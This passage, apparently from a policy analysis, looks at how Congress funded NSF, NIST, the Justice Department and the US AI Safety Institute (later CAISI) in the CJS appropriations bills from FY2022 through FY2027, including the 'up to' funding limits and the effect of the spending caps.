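An authorization gives an agency no budget authority, so NSF can't sign a grant against it, and nothing happens automatically if Congress provides less. The money for NSF and NIST had to come from the annual CJS bill. Congress could therefore endorse doubling in 2022 without deciding which other programs would get less, and the caps it adopted in 2023 made no exception for the science targets.

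NSF received $8.863 billion in FY2022, so doubling its budget would have meant about $17.7 billion in FY2027. Biden's FY2024 request of $11.4 billion would have moved toward that. But NSF received $8.75 billion in FY2026, slightly less than in the year the law passed, before accounting for inflation. NIST's budget came closer, growing 48 percent from FY2022 to FY2026, but its total includes earmarks and construction.

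The Senate committee still presented its FY2024 bill as progress, with $10.989 billion of "new funding" to carry out the law. That figure includes NSF's entire $9.5 billion budget, most of which would have continued existing work. The bill would have raised NSF's funding by $661 million over its regular FY2023 level, but the final act eliminated about two-thirds of that increase.

### How senators described the choice

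The committee's FY2024 report attributes "difficult but necessary decisions" to the Fiscal Responsibility Act. It calls the bill a "careful balance between the competing priorities" of law enforcement, national security, economic development, research and space exploration. The report does not explain how the committee weighed these priorities against each other.

That language also appears outside the capped years. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* repeats the sentence about balance almost word for word, but replaces the reference to the 2023 law with one to maintaining a responsible level of federal spending. Senators evidently see the same competition with or without caps, so the FY2024 wording is weak evidence that the caps changed how they ranked the agencies.

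Justice had its own unmet needs in FY2024, judging by the administration's request:

- **FBI operations:** Biden wanted $648 million more for the salaries account. Congress cut it by $32 million.
- **Federal prisons:** The request included $252 million more for salaries and expenses, and Congress provided no increase. The buildings account did receive the full $179.8 million requested.
- **Drug enforcement:** The Drug Enforcement Administration, which investigates fentanyl trafficking, received $4 million more instead of the $98 million requested.

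The Senate report supports most of these aims. It highlights grants to help communities respond to opioids and fentanyl, and money for prisons to carry out the First Step Act, a 2018 criminal justice reform. But it tells law enforcement agencies to "focus and streamline limited resources." The final act gave the Justice Department $3.9 billion less than the administration had requested and the science agencies $4.6 billion less.

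President Trump's FY2026 request would have cut funding for the science agencies by 33 percent and for the Justice Department by 4.6 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill* describes the final bill as rejecting cuts to both research and public safety.

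That was broadly accurate, although NSF's budget still fell 3.4 percent. Congress kept NSF's research account at $7.177 billion and made most of the cuts in science education ($234 million) and the agency's operating costs ($93 million). The FBI's budget fell 0.5 percent.

### The FBI headquarters dispute

The FY2026 bill also ran into a dispute over where to put the FBI's headquarters. The Trump administration had decided to move it to the Ronald Reagan Building in Washington, but Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, the senior Democrat on the CJS subcommittee, wanted it in Greenbelt, Maryland.

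On 10 July 2025, the committee adopted Van Hollen's amendment to stop the administration from using federal money to move the headquarters anywhere else. Republicans then switched their votes on the whole bill from yes to no, according to the Space Foundation's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Markup* (2025). Before the switch, the bill had been passing 21 to 6, Axios (2025) reported. The committee put the bill aside and approved it on 17 July by 19 to 10.

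The dispute delayed the bill by a week and seems to have lost it Democratic votes, but there is little sign that it affected science funding. Van Hollen's amendment concerned where the headquarters would be, not how much any agency would receive. The resulting bill had $9 billion for NSF, Axios reported, only $60 million below FY2025 and more than twice the President's request. It had just $15 million for FBI construction, so a costly new building was not taking money from research.

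NSF lost another $250 million before the bill became law in January 2026. By then the House and Senate had negotiated a final version, after a 43-day government shutdown that COSSA's *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) describes. Those negotiations are a more likely cause of the loss than a disagreement the committee had moved past six months earlier.

### FY2027

Trump's FY2027 request would raise Justice funding by 13 percent, with an 18 percent increase for the FBI, and cut NSF by 55 percent. The House bill would make smaller changes in the same direction, adding $1.563 billion (4.2 percent) for Justice and cutting $1.75 billion (20 percent) from NSF. It would keep NASA's budget the same.

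The House gave its CJS subcommittee $670 million less than the FY2026 level, so the subcommittee could increase Justice Department funding only by cutting other parts of the bill or finding offsets. NSF would take the largest cut. This is the clearest case since 2023 of law enforcement gaining at the expense of science, and it reverses what House Republicans proposed in both capped years. The House Appropriations Committee adopted the bill 32 to 28, according to the University of Washington's *CJS Bill Clears House Appropriations Committee*.

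A larger total made it easier for the Senate to fund both science and law enforcement. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a draft FY2027 CJS bill on 12 November that provides $81.06 billion, about $3 billion more than the final FY2026 bill. The draft would give the FBI $11.5 billion, slightly more than the House would, and keep NSF at about $8.8 billion.

Neither version is law. Smith's *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026) reports that Congress passed a continuing resolution on 1 September to fund the government through 11 December 2026. Negotiations over the final amounts were still under way in the session after the midterm elections, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

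## What the AI safety lines received

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) got its first funding in the FY2024 CJS agreement, which let NIST spend up to $10 million on it. The Senate Appropriations Committee later approved up to $47.7 million, but that bill never became law. By FY2026 the caps had ended and the Trump administration had renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but the limit was still $10 million. The caps help explain why the first amount was small, but not why it stayed the same after they ended.

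### How firmly a line binds an agency

Budget watchers use "line" loosely for almost any amount that Congress attaches to a named program. The most binding kind is an appropriation in the law itself, which AISI never had. For FY2024, Congress appropriated $1.08 billion to NIST's research account, STRS. NIST may not exceed that amount, and it needs legal authority to move money to another account.

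Most directions on how to spend the money within an account come from an explanatory statement, which the negotiators publish alongside the final bill. The FY2024 act gave its statement the same effect as one from a conference committee, the group that traditionally settles differences between the House and Senate. But the Supreme Court held in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) that such directions do not legally bind an agency spending a lump sum unless Congress writes them into the law. Agencies usually follow them anyway, because the same committees write their next budget.

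The Congressional Record's *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mrs. Murray* (2024) uses several kinds of wording for NIST:

- **An exact amount:** NIST had to give each earmarked project the sum listed for it, $222.8 million in all from STRS.
- **"No less than":** NIST had to spend at least its FY2023 level on AI research and measurement.
- **"Up to":** NIST could spend any amount below the limit, including nothing.
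- **No amount:** The negotiators told NIST to study age-verification technology and encouraged it to do more on AI and quantum science, without giving a figure for either.

The statement reads, "Within the funds provided, up to $10,000 ..." The $10 million was therefore part of STRS, so any money for the institute left less for NIST's other research. Because "up to" set a maximum but no minimum, AISI had a weaker claim on the account than a university with a $5 million earmark.

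### From the first $10 million to the request for $47.7 million

The Commerce Department announced AISI in November 2023, after the fiscal year had begun but before Congress had passed a CJS bill. Early in 2024, Democratic Senators Maria Cantwell and Martin Heinrich and Republican Senators Todd Young and Mike Rounds wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee in support of initial funding for AISI. Cantwell chaired the Commerce Committee, which oversees NIST but does not set its budget.

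The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* welcomed "$10 million in initial funding" without mentioning that this was a maximum. NIST planned to use the money for three things:

- hiring experts in red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and in measuring what AI models can do
- helping to form a joint research center on AI evaluation and safety
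- supporting the AISI Consortium, which was to bring the results into industry

The table shows how the amounts changed, in millions of dollars. The STRS totals include earmarks, except for the FY2025 request and the FY2025 enacted amount.

| | AISI or CAISI | STRS account |
|---|---:|---:|
| FY2024 enacted | up to 10 | 1,080 |
| FY2025 request | 47.7 (increase for AI work) | 975 |
| FY2025 Senate bill | up to 47.7 | 1,064 |
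| FY2025 enacted | up to 10 | 857 |
| FY2026 enacted | up to 10 | 1,249 |
| FY2027 House bill | up to 15 | 1,000 |

The Biden administration requested the additional $47.7 million in March 2024 for AI research, standards and testing. This was about 40 percent of the $118 million increase it sought for NIST's own research programs.

In July the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a CJS bill with the same figure. The bill would have let NIST use up to $47.7 million to expand and run AISI, according to *Americans for Responsible Innovation Applauds Inclusion of AI Funding in Senate Appropriations* (Gastfriend, 2024). Eric Gastfriend, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, said the committee had acted on ARI's request.

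The bill's $47.7 million for AISI matched the administration's request, and MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reported that the bill "fully funds" it. But the administration had asked for an increase in STRS, while the committee set a limit of "up to" $47.7 million within STRS, which didn't guarantee AISI the full amount. The Senate's STRS total was $16 million lower than in FY2024, though NIST's own programs could still have grown if earmarks had fallen by more than that.

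Congress then passed the full-year continuing resolution instead of the Senate bill. The resolution kept the FY2024 arrangement for AISI through September 2025, according to a letter organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). NIST could therefore still spend up to $10 million on the institute, out of an STRS account of $857 million.

### The coalition's case for more

ARI sent that letter to the leaders of the Senate Appropriations Committee and its CJS subcommittee in May 2025. Two dozen organizations signed it, including the AI company Anthropic, Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Future of Life Institute. They asked for the full $47.7 million increase in FY2026, arguing that any system of AI governance needs standards and test methods in place before it can work.

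The signers also argued that a cut of more than 10 percent to NIST's budget in FY2024 had made its AI work harder to sustain. The cut fell on construction rather than on STRS, which weakens this argument. The letter is more convincing about NIST's buildings, describing how researchers improvise because their facilities are in disrepair.

The Trump administration had not yet published a detailed NIST budget. Its FY2026 outline contained a single item for the agency and did not mention AI. The Senate Appropriations Committee later put the proposed cut to NIST's research and standards work at $150 million. The administration's stated complaint, MeriTalk reported, was that NIST had funded school curricula that promoted a "radical climate agenda."

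### CAISI after the caps

Congress rejected that cut in the FY2026 act. The explanatory statement, as Federal Budget IQ quotes it, gives NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million to expand that work through CAISI.

Even supporters sometimes described these terms imprecisely. Americans for Responsible Innovation described the $55 million as "up to" that amount, although it was a minimum. Its letter to House appropriators (2026) then described the $10 million as "allocated" to CAISI, though NIST was free to spend less. NIST could arguably also have spent more than $10 million on CAISI, because the limit applies to money for expanding NIST's AI work through the center. The rest of the $55 million might have paid for some of the center's existing activities.

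STRS grew by $392 million that year, but none of the increase seems to have gone to NIST's laboratories. House Appropriations Committee Democrats say the House's FY2027 bill would cut NIST research outside earmarks by $119 million, to $725 million. That implies about $844 million in FY2026, slightly less than the $857 million in FY2025. If so, the entire increase went to earmarks, and CAISI's limit remained about 1.2 percent of the money NIST controlled.

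The House's FY2027 bill would raise the limit to $15 million while cutting STRS by a fifth. But the House Appropriations Committee (2026) wants CAISI's money to cover a new grant program for the security of AI chips, including ways to verify where a chip is. Location checks could help the government detect chips smuggled abroad despite export controls. The committee does not say how much of the $15 million should go to the grants, so CAISI could end up with little more for testing AI models than it has now.

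The same report gives NIST several other AI tasks without separate funding. NIST would have 180 days to publish security guidance for open-source AI models and create a voluntary framework for managing AI security risks, covering supply chains, model testing and access to data. The committee also wants AI resources for small businesses. For comparison, it sets aside up to $8 million to train first responders to use drones, up to $6 million for standards on screening synthetic DNA orders and $25 million for forensic science.

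The Senate's plans for CAISI are less clear. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans list AI among the fields that their draft's $1.1 billion for NIST would support, but their summary does not break that total down by program. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) describes the November drafts as ending a long delay on science budgets. The two chambers then had less than a month to agree before the December deadline.

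### A larger authorization

In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from FY2027 through FY2032, twice the FY2026 limit. As with the CHIPS and Science Act, the authorization would provide no money until Congress appropriated it.

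Obernolte considered $20 million "insufficient" for the center's planned duties and proposed $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The $100 million would equal about 14 percent of the non-earmarked research money in the House's FY2027 bill. Obernolte withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the center needed. A proposal to lift the bill's limit on hiring technical experts was also withdrawn.

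Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, also favored more than $20 million but did not want to "undermine future progress on the bill." He may have feared that a larger figure would lose the bill votes later. Committee members all voted to keep the center and raised doubts only about the amount. The White House was also open to an increase. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte at a January hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources," FedScoop (2026) reported.

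### NSF and the National AI Research Resource

The Science Committee also voted 29 to 0 to write the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) into law. NAIRR began as a pilot in 2024 and gives researchers and students access to computing power, data and software. Obernolte argued that without it, only large companies might be able to afford advanced AI research. Another bill would have NSF support training for people who can build trustworthy AI systems.

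These votes created no budget authority. Americans for Responsible Innovation has lobbied appropriators for NAIRR funding alongside money for NIST.

Named lines are also a poor guide to how much NSF spends on AI safety. The agency can award grants for AI safety work from its research account of more than $7 billion without Congress naming an amount. NIST has much less room to do this, because its own research programs had $857 million in FY2024 and much of that paid for established laboratories.

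### Did the caps keep the amounts small?

The best argument for blaming the caps is that NIST's research money was tight. The final FY2024 act gave NIST's research programs $45 million less than the Senate's bill would have, a difference more than four times AISI's limit. AISI was new and had to compete with programs that already had staff and equipment. Spending the full $47.7 million in FY2025 would have taken 5.6 percent of NIST's research money, and the continuing resolution provided no increase to pay for it.

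But $10 million was only about 0.012 percent of the new funding in the FY2024 CJS act. STRS earmarks were 22 times as large, and negotiators added $104 million to them over the same months. Redirecting a tenth of that increase would have doubled AISI's limit without raising the bill's total.

The Senate committee also included $47.7 million for AISI while the FY2025 caps were in force, although emergency money helped raise its CJS bill $5.2 billion above the FY2024 level that MeriTalk reported. AISI did not get the higher limit because Congress never finished the bill. A continuing resolution generally repeats last year's terms. This harms a new program more than an established laboratory, because the laboratory keeps roughly the budget it had while a program that was about to grow nearly fivefold stays at its starting size.

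The caps may have contributed to that failure, since the two chambers disagreed over how much to add on top of them. But they can't explain why CAISI's limit stayed at $10 million in FY2026, when Congress passed a full CJS bill, no longer faced automatic cuts and increased STRS by 46 percent. If the House Democrats' figures are right, the laboratories were under as much pressure as before, this time because Congress chose to spend the increase on earmarks.

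Congress was more generous to another part of the Commerce Department's AI work. Funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips and other technology, rose from $191 million in FY2024 to $235 million in FY2026. The Senate's FY2027 draft would give the bureau $414 million. The bureau's job is much broader than AI, so its budget isn't a direct measure of support for AI policy. Still, its $44 million increase by FY2026 was larger than the $37.7 million needed to raise CAISI's limit to the level the Senate committee approved in 2024.
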